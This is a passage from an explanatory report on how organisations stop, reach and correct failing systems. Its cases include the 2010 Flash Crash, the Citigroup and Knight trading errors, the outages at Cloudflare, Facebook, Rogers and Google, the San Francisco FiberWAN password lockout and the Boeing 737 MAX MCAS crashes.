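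Trading resumed at 2:45:33. Prices steadied and then rose, and by 3:08 the E-mini was almost back to its level before the crash. The exchange's owner, CME Group (2010), credits the pause with the recovery because it let traders bring in new offers to buy. CME had an interest in defending its own safeguard, and one event cannot show what prices would have done without the pause. But its explanation fits the trading data. Kirilenko and colleagues found that the firms that normally buy from sellers and resell to buyers never held a combined net position of more than 6,000 contracts, while the fund was trying to sell 75,000. So the market needed other buyers, and the pause gave them time to arrive.

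Many individual shares and exchange-traded funds kept falling after the pause, and between 2:40 and 3:00 more than 20,000 trades took place at prices at least 60 percent away from those at 2:40. The fund's selling program continued until 2:51, by which time the market was rising, according to FOW's *Big E-Mini trade on a bad day caused flash crash, say regulators*. FOW's *US plan to prevent another Flash Crash* reports that regulators' advisers thought the pause had worked well but might be too short if major news caused a fall. The United States later added a safeguard that prevents individual shares from trading outside a band around their average price over the previous five minutes, according to *The 10th Anniversary of the Flash Crash* by SIFMA, the securities industry's trade association.

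The exchange could act within a second because it had chosen the trigger in advance and its computers could check for it continuously. The steps in the time condition (noticing, deciding and reaching the controls) therefore took almost no time. An unnecessary pause would have delayed traders by only five seconds, so the exchange could set a sensitive trigger.

A limit on price would have been less effective against Knight. The SEC found that in 75 of the 154 stocks, Knight had made more than a fifth of the trades and contributed to price moves of over 5 percent. In the other 79, the price alone might not have revealed the fault. The clearest evidence of the fault was Knight's rapidly growing position, which only a limit inside the firm could have caught early.

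### Citigroup's mistaken basket

On 2 May 2022, a trader at Citigroup's London securities business meant to sell $58 million of European shares but entered an order for $444 billion. The FCA's *Final Notice* (2024) and the PRA's *Final Notice* (2024), penalty decisions by two British financial regulators, report that the trader typed 58 million into the field for the number of index units instead of the field for their dollar value. One unit was worth $7,684.40, but a price feed was down and the software substituted a price of minus 1. The screen showed a value of minus 58 million, which looked close to the number the trader expected.

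At 08:56 a pop-up window listed 711 warnings, with only the first 18 visible without scrolling. Most came from soft blocks, all of which the trader overrode with a click. The rest came from hard blocks, which a trader cannot override. A second window showed the remaining total of about $196 billion, and the trader clicked "OK". The trading algorithm then began selling the shares in small pieces scheduled over the rest of the day.

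| What happened to the orders | Number of stocks | Value |
|---|---|---|
| Trader enters the basket | 349 | $444 billion |
| Hard blocks stop orders before trading | 58 | $248 billion |
| Trading system does not accept orders | 7 | $7 billion |
| Controls suspend orders after selling begins | 242 | $163 billion |
| Orders remain free to trade | 42 | $24.6 billion |

Citigroup had sold $1.4 billion of shares by the time the trader cancelled the order. That was 0.3 percent of the mistaken order, but 24 times what the trader had meant to sell. An index of European shares fell by just over 4 percent within five minutes of the first sales, and Citigroup lost $48 million.

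The trader noticed the error at 09:07, when another system showed a large and growing short position instead of the expected long one. The trader cancelled the order at 09:10:30 "after several attempts". At the average rate of about $100 million a minute, Citigroup sold roughly another $350 million of shares in those three and a half minutes.

The usual monitoring team was on leave, and the desk covering for it did not escalate 284 alerts about unusually large orders. When that desk noticed the market falling, it telephoned other trading desks and searched the newswires for the cause. Another team raised the alarm by e-mail at 09:31, 20 minutes after the trader had cancelled the order, and followed up four hours later when nobody replied.

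A hard limit on the total value of a basket would have stopped the whole order before any trading. Citigroup's equivalent desk in New York had used such a limit since 2013, and it was set at $4 billion at the time of the incident. The bank did not extend it to London until 11 days later. Another control suspended trading in a share once its price moved by a set percentage. Citigroup had raised that threshold from 5 to 15 percent during the market turmoil of March 2020 and never reviewed it. At 5 percent, the control would have suspended more of the orders.

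### What the rules on stopping require

The SEC adopted the American market access rule in November 2010 for brokers with direct access to exchanges. They must have controls that block any order that would take the firm past a preset capital limit, or that appears to be mistaken or duplicated, before it reaches the market. Firms must review these controls regularly, and the chief executive must certify them every year. The rule also contains a general duty to manage the risks of market access, which the SEC interpreted in Knight's case as requiring clear guidance for technical staff on when to disconnect a malfunctioning system.

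European Union law is more explicit about stopping. Under *Commission Delegated Regulation (EU) 2017/589* (2017), a firm that trades by algorithm must have "kill functionality", the ability to immediately cancel any or all of its unexecuted orders on every exchange it uses. It must also be able to trace each order to an algorithm and to a trader, desk or client, so that it can cancel the faulty orders without cancelling the rest. According to *Kill functionality* (2017), guidance from the EU's markets regulator, ESMA, the firm may use a combination of switches and procedures rather than one physical button or piece of software, as long as a single decision can withdraw all the orders or any part of them.

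The European Commission's *Commission Delegated Regulation (EU) 2017/584* (2017) requires exchanges, too, to be able to cancel a member's orders if the member asks because it is technically unable to do so itself, or if the market contains mistaken duplicate orders. A firm can therefore stop its orders without relying on its own failing systems.

Kill functionality would not have been enough for Knight because it only cancels unexecuted orders. It would not have undone the trades already made or stopped the router from sending more orders. The first EU regulation addresses these problems separately. It requires an automatic limit on how many times a trading strategy can repeat, after which the system must switch itself off until a designated staff member turns it back on. Firms also need a plan, tested every year, for shutting down without disrupting the market and for managing any remaining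 positions. Alerts must appear within five seconds, and firms must check that their controls can handle twice the highest volume of the previous six months. A tool like Knight's PMON, which fell behind in heavy trading, should fail that check.

### From a written rule to a working stop

Knight was already subject to the market access rule when it failed. Its compliance staff had reviewed the firm's controls before the rule took effect and judged them sufficient. According to the SEC, the staff had mostly listed the existing controls and confirmed that each worked as intended. They had not considered what would happen if SMARS malfunctioned, or that PMON could not block an order. In March 2012 the chief executive signed a certificate stating that Knight had "processes" to comply, which was not what the rule required. The SEC called this an unintentional drafting error.

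Knight had also had a warning in October 2011, when one of its desks traded on leftover test data and the firm lost nearly $7.5 million. Knight changed that system to stop quoting prices after its first trade, but did not ask whether other systems needed a similar stop. The SEC (2013) fined the firm $12 million for the August 2012 failure, in its first enforcement action under the rule.

Citigroup's controls blocked or suspended most of the mistaken order, whereas Knight had almost no controls to stop its router. But the PRA found that Citigroup tested its controls one system at a time and never followed an order through all of them, a test that could have exposed the gaps. Traders had also changed one limit on order values 985 times in about a year without the required approval.

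In May 2021, Citigroup came close to repeating Knight's failure. One of its systems began sending an exchange about 600 duplicate orders a second for a single stock. The bank had a control to block duplicates, but it had been off since January. Staff had asked for some redundant checks to be removed, and a software bug had disabled this one as well. The monitoring teams received no alert because the disabled control was supposed to generate it. The exchange noticed the problem at 14:27, and Citigroup had stopped the orders by 14:45, after sending more than a million. At 600 a second, a million orders take about 30 minutes, so the fault had probably been running for about 12 minutes before the exchange noticed. As with Knight, enforcement began only after a public failure. 11KBW (2024), the chambers of a barrister who advised the PRA, describes the penalty as the PRA's first under its algorithmic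 trading rules.

More recent evidence suggests that firms have the required controls but do not always manage or test them well. The FCA's *Multi-firm review of algorithmic trading controls* (2025) examined ten trading firms under the British version of the EU standards. All ten had adequate controls for blocking orders, but some had not clearly assigned responsibility for them, some had outdated policies or weak testing, and some had left parts of the standards out of their self-assessments. The review relied on documents, data requests and meetings, so its findings do not show how quickly any of the firms could stop trading. According to the FCA's *Information on algorithmic trading controls* (2025), the regulator asked two of the firms for formal assurances of improvement. National regulators in the EU had applied the rules differently, and in February 2026 ESMA (2026) issued guidance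 on controls, testing and outsourcing to make their supervision more consistent.

A written rule makes it more likely that a stop control exists, but does not guarantee that the control works. A timed drill in which staff stop a realistic runaway order as it passes through all the firm's systems would be better evidence.

### A stop control that caused an outage

Cloudflare, an American company that delivers and protects websites, caused an outage on 5 December 2025 by using its own kill switch. Cloudflare (2025) explains that engineers were rolling out protection against a newly disclosed security flaw, and the rollout required the company's firewall to examine more data. An internal testing tool could not handle the increase, but it was not needed at the time and had no effect on customers, so the engineers decided to turn it off.

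Cloudflare followed its standard procedure and used a kill switch designed to disable misbehaving firewall rules quickly. Most firewall rules block, log or skip a web request, but the testing tool relied on an "execute" rule, which runs another set of rules. Cloudflare had used the kill switch several times in earlier incidents, but never on an "execute" rule. The switch correctly skipped the rule. Then, because of a bug that had been there for years, a later part of the program looked for the results that the rule would normally have produced, found nothing and crashed.

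The Cloudflare outage of December 5, 2025 lasted 25 minutes and affected websites that accounted for about 28 percent of the company's web traffic. Those websites returned an error for almost every request. *Quick takes on the Dec 5 Cloudflare outage* (2025), a commentary on the blog Surfing Complexity, sums up the incident as being "burned by a system designed to improve reliability".

The kill switch was dangerous partly because it was fast. Cloudflare had been introducing the larger data size gradually so that engineers could catch problems early, but the kill switch used a separate system that sent changes to every server within seconds. The company was already reviewing that system after an outage in November. An emergency stop control has to work quickly, but this was not an emergency, so the engineers could have turned off the testing tool on a few servers first. The crash would then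 have affected far fewer websites.

Cloudflare plans to roll out configuration changes gradually, with health checks and quick rollback. It is also changing its software so that a server given a faulty configuration file returns to a known good state or lets traffic through instead of rejecting it. Letting traffic through keeps websites online but may also let an attack past the firewall, so some customers will probably get to choose. Cloudflare named the program "Code Orange: Fail Small" and gave it priority over all other work (Cloudflare, 2025). The kill switch would still need to be tested on every type of rule before an emergency, because its use in real incidents had shown only that it worked on the types involved in those incidents.

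### Stopping first or diagnosing first

Knight's technicians tried to find the fault before stopping the system. Whether that is reasonable depends on how much harm the system does while they look. With h again standing for the harm per minute, let c be the cost per minute of having the system off, t the time needed to find the fault, and K the one-off cost of stopping and restarting. Stopping first is better when

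h × t > c × t + K

Knight's losses, h, averaged about $10 million a minute. Disconnecting its order router, SMARS, would have interrupted customers' orders, but SMARS carried only about 1 percent of American share trading, so the interruption would probably have cost far less.

The technicians did not know h at the time, and their monitor was giving them inaccurate figures. They needed a simpler signal that they could use without understanding the fault. The SEC suggested comparing the child orders leaving the router with the parent orders entering it. On a normal day, the child orders would add up to no more than the parent orders. Knight could have instructed staff, or programmed the software, to disconnect SMARS whenever the child order total clearly exceeded the parent order total.

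Diagnosing the problem before stopping the system makes more sense when stopping is very harmful, or when nobody knows what stopping will do, as with the restart that FirstEnergy's operators refused. Cloudflare could not switch off its servers, because that would have taken down the websites it was trying to restore.

Cloudflare instead reversed its latest change, a step that had gone badly wrong at Knight. Automated alerts arrived at 08:50, three minutes after the change. Engineers reversed it at 09:11, and all traffic was back to normal a minute later. The reversal worked because the servers had been handling the same traffic that morning before the change. At Knight, the old code had not handled orders with the reused flag since 2003, and the firm had since moved the code's counter. Before a rollback, engineers should therefore check whether the older version ever worked with the inputs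 it is about to receive. If they cannot tell, disconnecting the system is safer.

Staff also need permission in advance to stop a system before consulting anyone. When a Citigroup system sent duplicate orders in May 2021, the IT team asked a trading desk for approval before cancelling the parent order. The cancellation finished 18 minutes after the exchange noticed the problem, long enough for the system to send about 650,000 orders at the reported rate. A standing instruction could have let the IT team cancel first and tell the desk afterwards.

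## Losing the way in to the controls

Staff who notice a failure and decide to act still have to reach the controls. Their access can fail together with the system, as it did at Facebook in 2021 and at the Canadian telecoms company Rogers in 2022. In both cases a mistake during maintenance took down the company's network, which engineers needed to log in and fix the problem. Access can also depend on one person. In San Francisco in 2008, the city's network ran normally for 12 days, but the technology department could not change anything on it because the only engineer with the passwords refused to hand them over.

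### How engineers reach a network

A computer network carries data in small packets. Routers pass each packet towards its destination and exchange information about which addresses they can reach. Separate networks do this through the border gateway protocol (BGP). If a company stops announcing a route to one of its servers, the rest of the internet can no longer reach that server, even if it is running normally. The domain name system (DNS) translates the names people use into the numerical addresses routers use.

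Engineers mostly manage routers remotely, usually over the same network that carries everyone else's data, so a fault that stops the traffic can also keep them from logging in to fix it. Out-of-band access avoids this problem by giving them a separate route directly to the equipment, such as a telephone line or another company's internet connection.

### Facebook's disconnected data centers

On 4 October 2021, a maintenance command disconnected Facebook's entire backbone, the network of fiber-optic cables that links its data centers around the world, according to an explanation the company published the next day. The command was meant to check how much backbone capacity was available. Facebook had an audit tool to block dangerous commands, but a bug in the tool let this one through.

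A safeguard then made the failure worse. Facebook runs its DNS servers at smaller sites, and they stop announcing their routes if they lose contact with the main data centers. This is sensible when one site has a bad connection. But on 4 October every site lost contact at once, so all of them withdrew their routes. The DNS servers were still working, but nobody could reach them, so the rest of the internet could no longer find Facebook.

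The engineers could not log in over the disconnected network. Their out-of-band access was down too, and Facebook did not say why. Many of the internal tools they normally used to investigate relied on DNS and had stopped working. The company had to send engineers to the data centers, where its own defenses against intruders slowed them down. The buildings are hard to enter, and the routers are hard to modify even with physical access. The engineers had to go through special access procedures before they could confirm the fault and reconnect the backbone.

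They then had to bring the services back gradually, because power use at individual data centers had fallen by tens of megawatts and a sudden return of traffic could have damaged electrical systems or caused new crashes. Facebook had practiced this kind of restart in its "storm" drills, in which it takes a service, a data center or a whole region offline and then recovers it, and the restart went smoothly. But the company had never held a drill in which it lost the entire backbone, so the drills had not prepared staff to work without their usual way in.

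Facebook concluded that the strict security was worth a slower recovery from a rare mistake. That is reasonable for a social network, which can be offline for several hours without endangering many people. A telephone company has less time to recover, because its customers may need to call an ambulance.

### Rogers and the 14-hour search

Rogers carried its mobile, home internet and business traffic over one core network. At 4:43 a.m. on 8 July 2022, during an upgrade, staff deleted a filter that limited how much routing information certain routers sent to the core. The core routers had no protection against overload and crashed within 15 minutes. More than 12 million customers lost service, and Rogers did not fully restore it until 7:00 the next morning. Xona Partners' *Assessment of Rogers Networks for Resiliency and Reliability* (2024), an independent report for the Canadian telecoms regulator,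 the CRTC, explains why the recovery took so long.

Rogers had a management network for reaching its equipment, but it ran over the same core. When the core failed, staff working remotely lost access to the management network. Rogers's network operations center had no backup connection through another provider, so the company had to send people to the affected routers.

Rogers also had trouble contacting those people, because most of them used Rogers phones and home internet. Staff reached the operations center a little over two hours after the filter was deleted. After almost five hours, Rogers began sending SIM cards from competing carriers to employees at remote sites so that they could talk to the incident team.

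Rogers took about 14 hours to find the cause. The evidence was in the failed routers' error logs, which staff could not read at first. They had also made several changes that night and did not know which to reverse. They initially concentrated on the core routers, which had crashed, rather than the routers flooding them with data. At 6:00 a.m. the chief technology officer was still warning other phone companies about possible cyberattacks. Xona does not say how much of the delay came from the lack of access and how much from the mistaken diagnosis, but the two were connected, because without access engineers lacked the information they needed to choose a correction.

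Many Rogers customers could not reach 9-1-1. A phone normally looks for another company's network when it can't find its own, but Rogers' radio masts were still working, so many phones stayed connected to a network that could not complete the call. Some calls got through on older 2G and 3G equipment when the core network was briefly up, and some newer phones switched networks automatically. Removing the SIM card could also let a phone use another network, but Rogers did not tell its customers this. Rogers took almost four hours to notify the companies that run the 9-1-1 network. American rules adopted that November give companies 30 minutes from the discovery of an outage to do so.

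After the outage, Rogers built a separate management network with its own routers. It also connected the operations center and other important sites through outside providers, and gave everyone on its incident teams a backup SIM card. The company is also separating its mobile and wired core networks, at a planned cost of C$261 million. That should confine a similar fault to one network, but would not by itself give engineers access to the controls. According to the CRTC's *General Information*, the regulator's public file on the case, Rogers said in July 2025 that it had carried out all of Xona's recommendations, and in July 2026 that the measures were still effective.

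### Google's repair tools in the traffic jam

On 2 June 2019, Google's network was still running but was too congested for engineers' repair tools to work properly. Automation had shut down the software that controls the network's routes. Google Cloud (2019) traces the shutdown to two configuration mistakes and a bug. The control software was set to stop during maintenance and was wrongly marked as eligible for a rare type of maintenance. The bug let the maintenance program stop software in several physical locations at once, although the work was planned for only one.

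Google had designed the network to "fail static", meaning it keeps running on its last instructions if the control software stops. It did so for a few minutes, but then routes between some locations disappeared, and the affected regions lost more than half of their network capacity.

| Time (Pacific) | Event |
|---|---|
| 11:45 | Maintenance begins and the automation stops the control software. |
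| 11:47 | Google's engineers receive an alert. Customers begin to notice problems. |
| 13:01 | Engineers have found the cause and stop the automation. |
| 14:03 | They begin sending out rebuilt configuration data. |
| 15:19 | Network capacity starts to return. |
| 16:10 | Full service resumes. |

The engineers' tools had to compete with customers' traffic for the remaining capacity. Google followed its backup plans, lowering the priority of less important traffic and sending engineers to secure facilities built to withstand disasters, but both measures took time. Finding the cause and stopping the automation took 76 minutes.

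Stopping the automation did not restore the network, because the control software had lost its configuration data in several locations. Engineers had to rebuild and distribute the data, and another 138 minutes passed before capacity began to return.

Google promised to store the configuration data in each location, which it expected to make recovery about ten times faster. It also planned to make the network run for longer without its controls, which increases T, the tolerable time in the time condition. If storing the data had cut the 138 minutes to about 14, a network that could run unattended for an hour and a half would have let engineers recover before customers noticed. But running for longer without controls also carries some risk, because a network that runs on old instructions may not adapt to a new fault, such as a cut cable.

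### San Francisco's single set of passwords

San Francisco's FiberWAN network connected more than 65 city departments to e-mail, databases and the internet. Terry Childs, the city's principal network engineer, built most of it and from spring 2007 was the only person who could change its settings. The California Court of Appeal's *P. v. Childs* (2013) describes how his managers learned of this and let it continue.

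In May 2007 a department had trouble reaching a state database while Childs was away. His supervisor, Herbert Tong, asked another engineer to fix it and learned that the engineer had no access. Tong recognized that the city now depended on one person, but he was under pressure to finish the network and feared that Childs would work less productively if confronted. When Childs took longer leave, he gave Tong a sealed envelope that he said contained the passwords. Tong returned it unopened each time to prove that he had not used them, so the city never checked whether the passwords worked.

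In February 2008 Tong told Childs to give the other engineer access, and then to give Tong the passwords. Childs refused both times. In June he had an angry confrontation with a new security manager who had come to list the network's equipment, and the city decided to reassign him. At a meeting on 9 July, managers asked him for the passwords while technicians listened by speakerphone, ready to test them. Childs first denied having access and then gave incorrect passwords. The city put him on leave, and police arrested him three days later.

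The city still owned the equipment and could enter the buildings, which would normally be enough to reset a router. Tong had counted on this as his fallback, but Childs had blocked every method the engineers might have tried.

| Possible way in | Why it failed |
|---|---|
| Resetting the password on a core router | A reset requires a restart. Childs had kept the routers' settings only in memory that loses its contents when the power goes off, so a restart would have erased them. |
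| Connecting a cable to the router's console port | Childs had disabled the ports on all five core routers on 8 July. |
| Loading a backup copy of the settings | The city had none. Childs had an encrypted copy on a disc in his backpack during the meeting, and left with it. |
| Dialing in through the emergency modems | Childs had installed them himself and protected them with his own passwords. |
| Guessing or obtaining the right password | Since the morning of 9 July, the core routers had accepted logins from only one computer. |

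City staff, outside consultants and engineers from Cisco, which made the routers, first tried to regain access using only methods that would not interrupt service. By 17 July it was clear that these would not succeed soon, so they tried more aggressive methods that risked some disruption, but they still could not get in. Experts at the trial estimated that fewer than one in a thousand Cisco networks ever needed this kind of intervention.

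The network kept running throughout, so how long the city could tolerate the lockout depended on the electricity supply. The city had planned to cut the power at its main data center on 19 July for maintenance, but postponed the work after technicians realized that this could erase the network's settings. An accidental power cut could have done the same. In March a fire had cut the power to two core routers, though others took over their traffic.

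On 21 July Childs gave the passwords and backup settings to the mayor, Gavin Newsom, who visited him in jail. The first login attempt failed. According to *Loss of Network Control Incidents* (St Sauver, 2008), a talk to American university network managers, the passwords worked only from a connection in one room of the city's Hall of Justice, which the police department's computer administrator had not known about. Childs had to explain this before the city could get in.

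Even then the city could not rule out that Childs had another way in. In late August investigators found another of his devices on the network, and in September they still did not know where it was. A judge later ordered him to repay almost $1.5 million. About $380,000 of this was for the 12 days of attempts to regain access, and the other $1.1 million was for checking and securing the network afterwards. Rebuilding the settings from scratch would have cost an estimated $300,000 but could have disrupted city services for days.

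### How far the city's managers were to blame

In 2010 a jury convicted Childs of denying computer services to an authorized user, and a judge sentenced him to four years in prison. His lawyers had argued that the case was an employment dispute and that he had done no harm, since the network never stopped. The jury disagreed, and juror Jason Chilton told IT World Canada that being able to administer the network was itself a service. The appeal court upheld the conviction in 2013.

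Chilton, himself a network engineer, also blamed Childs's managers, telling ABC7 News that they "did everything wrong that they possibly could". Computerworld's *Sorting out the facts in the Terry Childs case*, written soon after the arrest, reported that budget cuts had reduced the department's staff, that Childs was on call at all hours, and that it was common knowledge there that he alone controlled the network. Childs maintained that his supervisors were not qualified to hold the passwords and that he was protecting the network. Prosecutors thought his motive was job security. He had told a colleague who was worried about layoffs that he had "the keys to the kingdom", which he later called a joke about his skills.

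The engineering experts at the trial gave Childs some support. Three testified that it was unwise to ask for a password over a speakerphone, and a defense expert said managers should not usually have access to network equipment. These objections concern how the city asked for the passwords and who would receive them, but Childs had also refused to share them with a fellow engineer. Richard Robinson, the department's chief operations officer, said in Government Technology's *Former San Francisco Network Admin Terry Childs Gets Prison Time* that the matter became criminal because Childs was denying the city access to its own equipment.

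The managers were responsible for letting one person keep sole control for more than a year after they learned of it. Staff shortages may explain how that began, but not why Childs disabled the console ports the day before the meeting. The managers' mistake matters more to an organization trying to prevent a lockout, because the organization can require a second administrator from the start but may not be able to predict who will refuse to cooperate.

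### Building a second way in

The most direct remedy is a separate management network, as at Rogers. But Facebook's out-of-band access failed along with its main network, so an organization has to check everything that the backup route uses, including its login system, DNS and the connection to the engineer's home. Cloudflare customers had a similar problem in June 2025, when they could not log in to the dashboard they use to control their websites. The three login methods listed in Cloudflare (2025), by password, through Google and through an employer's account, all relied on services that had failed. Customers could still send commands through Cloudflare's programming interface.

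Cloudflare's own engineers had the same weakness, because the company secures its systems with the products it sells. After the outages of late 2025, Cloudflare promised to remove such circular dependencies. By spring 2026, it had created backup ways to authorize staff for 18 important services. Before that, only a handful of people could use its emergency access, and they had few tools.

A backup connection that lets engineers reach the controls can also let intruders in. San Francisco's technology department had refused to buy the devices needed for emergency remote access, partly because it thought they were insecure. After the fire in March 2008, Childs installed his own, which kept no record of who used them. St Sauver pointed out that such connections could have been either a sensible emergency route or a secret back door, and that attackers search for exposed modems by dialing large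 numbers of telephone lines. Which of the two a connection is depends largely on whether other people know about it and can see when someone uses it. Xona argues that a properly separated management network can be easier to secure than the main one, since customers have no access to it. But an intruder who got into the management network could reach the controls of every router connected to it.

### Sharing the keys

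Giving passwords to more people makes a lockout less likely but misuse more likely. Suppose each key holder has a 10 percent chance of being unreachable or uncooperative in an emergency, and a 1 percent chance of misusing the access at some point. If these chances are independent, three arrangements compare as follows.

| Who can change the system | Chance of a lockout | Chance of misuse |
|---|---|---|
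| One person alone | 10% | 1% |
| Any one of three people | 0.1% | about 3% |
| Any two of three people, acting together | 2.8% | about 0.03% |

Requiring two of three people reduces both risks compared with a single key holder, but it takes longer because the organization has to reach two people before anyone can act. The figures are only an illustration, and the chances are often not independent. At Rogers, for example, three key holders with Rogers phones would all have been unreachable at the same time.

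Organizations also need to share the settings themselves. St Sauver advised giving a copy to someone who does not run the network, such as the head of security, and keeping older versions. A stolen copy would help an attacker, so it needs as much protection as the passwords. But without any copy, recovery depends on luck, as it did for the shipping company Maersk, which relied on a single surviving server after a cyberattack in 2017. In San Francisco, a tested copy would have let engineers reset the routers without fear of losing the settings.

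### Physical access and practice

If every remote route fails, somebody has to go to the equipment. Xona recommends having staff close to the most important sites, which would have saved Rogers several hours. But this also means more people could steal or damage the equipment. Some administrators try to limit that risk by turning off password recovery on the routers, so that a thief cannot reset them. St Sauver advised against this in most cases, because it can also lock out the owner, and a locked room already protects against thieves. Facebook secured both its buildings and its routers, and its engineers needed extra time to get into each.

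Drills can show which of these arrangements work, provided they cut off what a real failure would cut off. Rogers had held drills before 2022 without discovering that its operations center had no backup connection and its staff had too few backup SIM cards. Xona advised it to go beyond "tabletop" exercises, in which people only talk through a scenario. Cloudflare held a drill on 7 April 2026 with more than 200 people across its engineering department. A realistic drill can interrupt service, and more employees learn how to bypass the usual protections. Companies can limit the risk of an interruption by starting with one small site, but staff there would still need to manage without their normal phones and logins for the drill to be realistic.

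Engineers can sometimes avoid the need for emergency access by setting a timer before they make a change. The router automatically returns to its previous settings unless they confirm the change in time, which they cannot do if the change has cut them off. Rogers had not set up this feature on either group of routers in 2022. Xona could not tell whether it would have helped with the deleted filter. An engineer may confirm a change before its effects appear, and the timer can also reverse a good change if the engineer loses the connection for some other reason.

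## Automation that undoes the operators' corrections

Automation can also reverse a correction that people have made. On two Boeing 737 MAX airliners, in October 2018 and March 2019, flight-control software kept lowering the nose after the pilots had raised it, and both aircraft crashed. At Cloudflare on 18 November 2025, an automatic process issued a new configuration file every five minutes, so a faulty file could replace a good one within minutes. A system can also stay broken after the original fault is fixed. In October 2025, engineers at AWS, Amazon's cloud-computing business, restored a missing network address in under three hours but needed almost 12 more to get their services working normally.

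In each case, people had noticed trouble and could reach the controls, but s, the last term of the time condition, ends only when their correction holds.

### Repeated nose-down trim on Lion Air flight 610

The Boeing 737 MAX had a program, the Maneuvering Characteristics Augmentation System (MCAS), that lowered the nose if it rose too steeply while the pilots were flying by hand with the flaps (panels that extend from the wings at low speed) retracted. A vane on each side of the aircraft measured the angle of attack, the angle at which the wing meets the air, but MCAS used one vane at a time and did not compare the two.

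MCAS tilted the horizontal stabilizer, the small wing at the tail. Pilots can also tilt it, or "trim" the aircraft, with a switch that runs an electric motor or a wheel they turn by hand. For quick changes they push or pull the control column, which moves the elevator, a hinged panel along the back of the stabilizer.

Lion Air flight 610 took off from Jakarta on 29 October 2018 with a faulty reading from its left vane. KNKT's *Aircraft Accident Investigation Report* (2019), the official Indonesian account, reports a difference of about 21 degrees between the two vanes from the takeoff run to the end of the recording. The captain's control column shook for most of the flight to warn of a stall, and the two pilots' instruments showed different speeds and altitudes. The first officer spent several minutes finding and reading the checklist for unreliable airspeed.

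When the flaps were first retracted, the automatic trim system, MCAS, ran for about ten seconds and moved the stabilizer from 6.1 to 3.8 units, on a scale where zero is fully nose-down. The captain called for the flaps to be extended again, which disabled MCAS, and trimmed the nose up. About three minutes later the flaps were retracted a second time, and MCAS activated 21 times in just over five minutes. The crew trimmed the nose back up after every activation, and MCAS usually started again five seconds after they stopped. In KNKT's log, nose-down trim totals about 96 seconds and nose-up trim about two minutes. The captain's corrections kept the stabilizer between 4.5 and 6.3 units.

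He then asked the first officer to take over. In the next 50 seconds MCAS lowered the nose four more times, for 23 seconds in all, and the first officer trimmed it up for only ten seconds. The stabilizer went from 5.4 units to 0.3. The first officer pulled on the column with 93 pounds (42 kilograms) of force, but the aircraft was soon descending at more than 10,000 feet a minute. It crashed into the sea, killing all 189 people on board.

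MCAS could move the stabilizer only so far in one activation, but it could activate repeatedly, which, as The Seattle Times pointed out, gave it effectively unlimited power. At 2.3 units per activation, three activations without a correction would have moved the stabilizer from 6.1 units to the end of the scale.

The pilots could have disconnected the electric motor with two cutout switches between their seats. Another crew had the same fault on the aircraft's previous flight, from Denpasar to Jakarta. According to FlightGlobal, that crew worked through several checklists, including one for a runaway stabilizer, and regained control with the switches. KNKT thought it may have helped that they knew engineers had just replaced the vane. Their captain flew on to Jakarta with the column still shaking, a decision KNKT called "highly unusual". The crew of flight 610 took over the aircraft without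 knowing what had gone wrong or how the previous crew had solved it.

### The decision to keep the fleet flying

After the crash, the Federal Aviation Administration (FAA), the American regulator, ordered airlines to give pilots instructions for dealing with unwanted nose-down trim. Aviation Week's *Ethiopian-Led 737 MAX Probe Ignores Human Factors Issues* notes that regulators did not require formal training. The FAA let the MAX keep flying while Boeing worked on a software fix.

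In an internal analysis from December 2018, the FAA estimated that the fleet would have about 15 more fatal crashes over its lifetime if Boeing left the software unchanged. A House committee released the analysis a year later. Over a fleet life of 30 to 45 years, 15 crashes average out to one every two or three years, or about a one-in-five chance of a crash in a six-month period. The estimated risk during the six-month wait for new software was much lower than that average, because airlines had fewer than 400 of the aircraft and the analysis covered a future fleet of thousands.

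So the FAA had some reason to think a short wait was tolerable, if pilots could carry out the instructions in a real emergency. The second crash came just over four months after the first. The United States grounded the MAX on 13 March 2019, after other countries had already done so.

### Why the Ethiopian crew could not turn the wheel

Ethiopian Airlines flight 302 crashed shortly after leaving Addis Ababa on 10 March 2019, killing all 157 people on board. SKYbrary's *B38M, en-route south east of Addis Ababa Ethiopia, 2019* records four MCAS activations, all caused by a failed left vane. Unlike the Lion Air pilots, this crew used the cutout switches.

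1. MCAS activated twice and left the aircraft trimmed strongly nose-down.
2. About two and a half minutes after takeoff, the first officer called twice for the cutout switches, and the captain agreed.
3. Six seconds later MCAS sent a third command. The stabilizer did not move, which AVweb's *Report At Odds With Claim That Ethiopian Pilots Followed Boeing Guidance (Updated)* takes as confirmation that the switches had worked.
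4. The aircraft was still trimmed nose-down. The pilots held the nose up by pulling on the column with a force that, according to Aviation Safety Network, varied between 80 and 110 pounds (36 to 50 kilograms). The captain asked the first officer to try the manual wheel. After several seconds of intense effort, the first officer told him that it was not working.
5. The crew later made two brief nose-up commands with the electric switch, so they had evidently reconnected the motor. MCAS activated for the fourth time, and the aircraft dived.

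The wheel turns a long screw that tilts the stabilizer. When the pilots pulled back to raise the nose, the elevator put extra load on the stabilizer, which made the screw harder to turn. Speed made this worse. The force of the air rises with the square of the speed, so flying 40 percent faster roughly doubles the load on the tail. Flight 302 had a trim error of 2.5 degrees and its engines were still at takeoff thrust, according to Aviation Week's *ET302 Interim Report Fingers MAX Flight-Control System, Offers No Analysis*. Letting go of the column would have reduced the load on the wheel, but the nose would have dropped while the aircraft was close to the ground.

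The cutout switches stopped MCAS, but they also disconnected the electric motor, the only quick way to correct the trim. The crew would have been in a better position if they had first used the motor to raise the nose and then thrown the switches within the five seconds before MCAS activated again. The instructions issued after the Lion Air crash included using electric trim to relieve the force on the column before using the switches, but only as an option.

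### What the investigators dispute

All the investigators agree that MCAS, acting on a false reading, repeatedly lowered the nose of flight 302. The Ethiopian Aircraft Accident Investigation Bureau's *Investigation Report on Accident to the B737-MAX8 Reg. ET-AVJ* (2022) gave this as the probable cause. AeroInside's *Ethiopian B38M near Bishoftu on Mar 10th 2019, impacted terrain after departure* quotes the report as calling the system's inputs "repetitive and uncommanded". The American and French investigators wanted the cause to include the crew's handling of the trim and engine thrust. Both published their objections separately, which Flightradar24 describes as highly unusual. The American board said it did so because the Ethiopian bureau had left the board's comments out of the final report (NTSB, 2022).

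National interests may have influenced each account, since Ethiopia was investigating its own airline and the United States had designed and certified the aircraft. France had less at stake, which gives its support for the American criticism some weight. The thrust setting and the early use of the cutout switches both made the wheel harder to turn. But the crew had only a few minutes to work this out, with a shaking column and conflicting instruments. They would not have faced the problem if MCAS had compared readings from the two vanes.

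Boeing says the redesigned MCAS software turns on only if both vanes agree and activates only once in response to a false reading, and that pilots can always overcome it by pulling on the column. The company also updated its manuals and pilot training. The worldwide grounding lasted 20 months.

### A faulty file every five minutes

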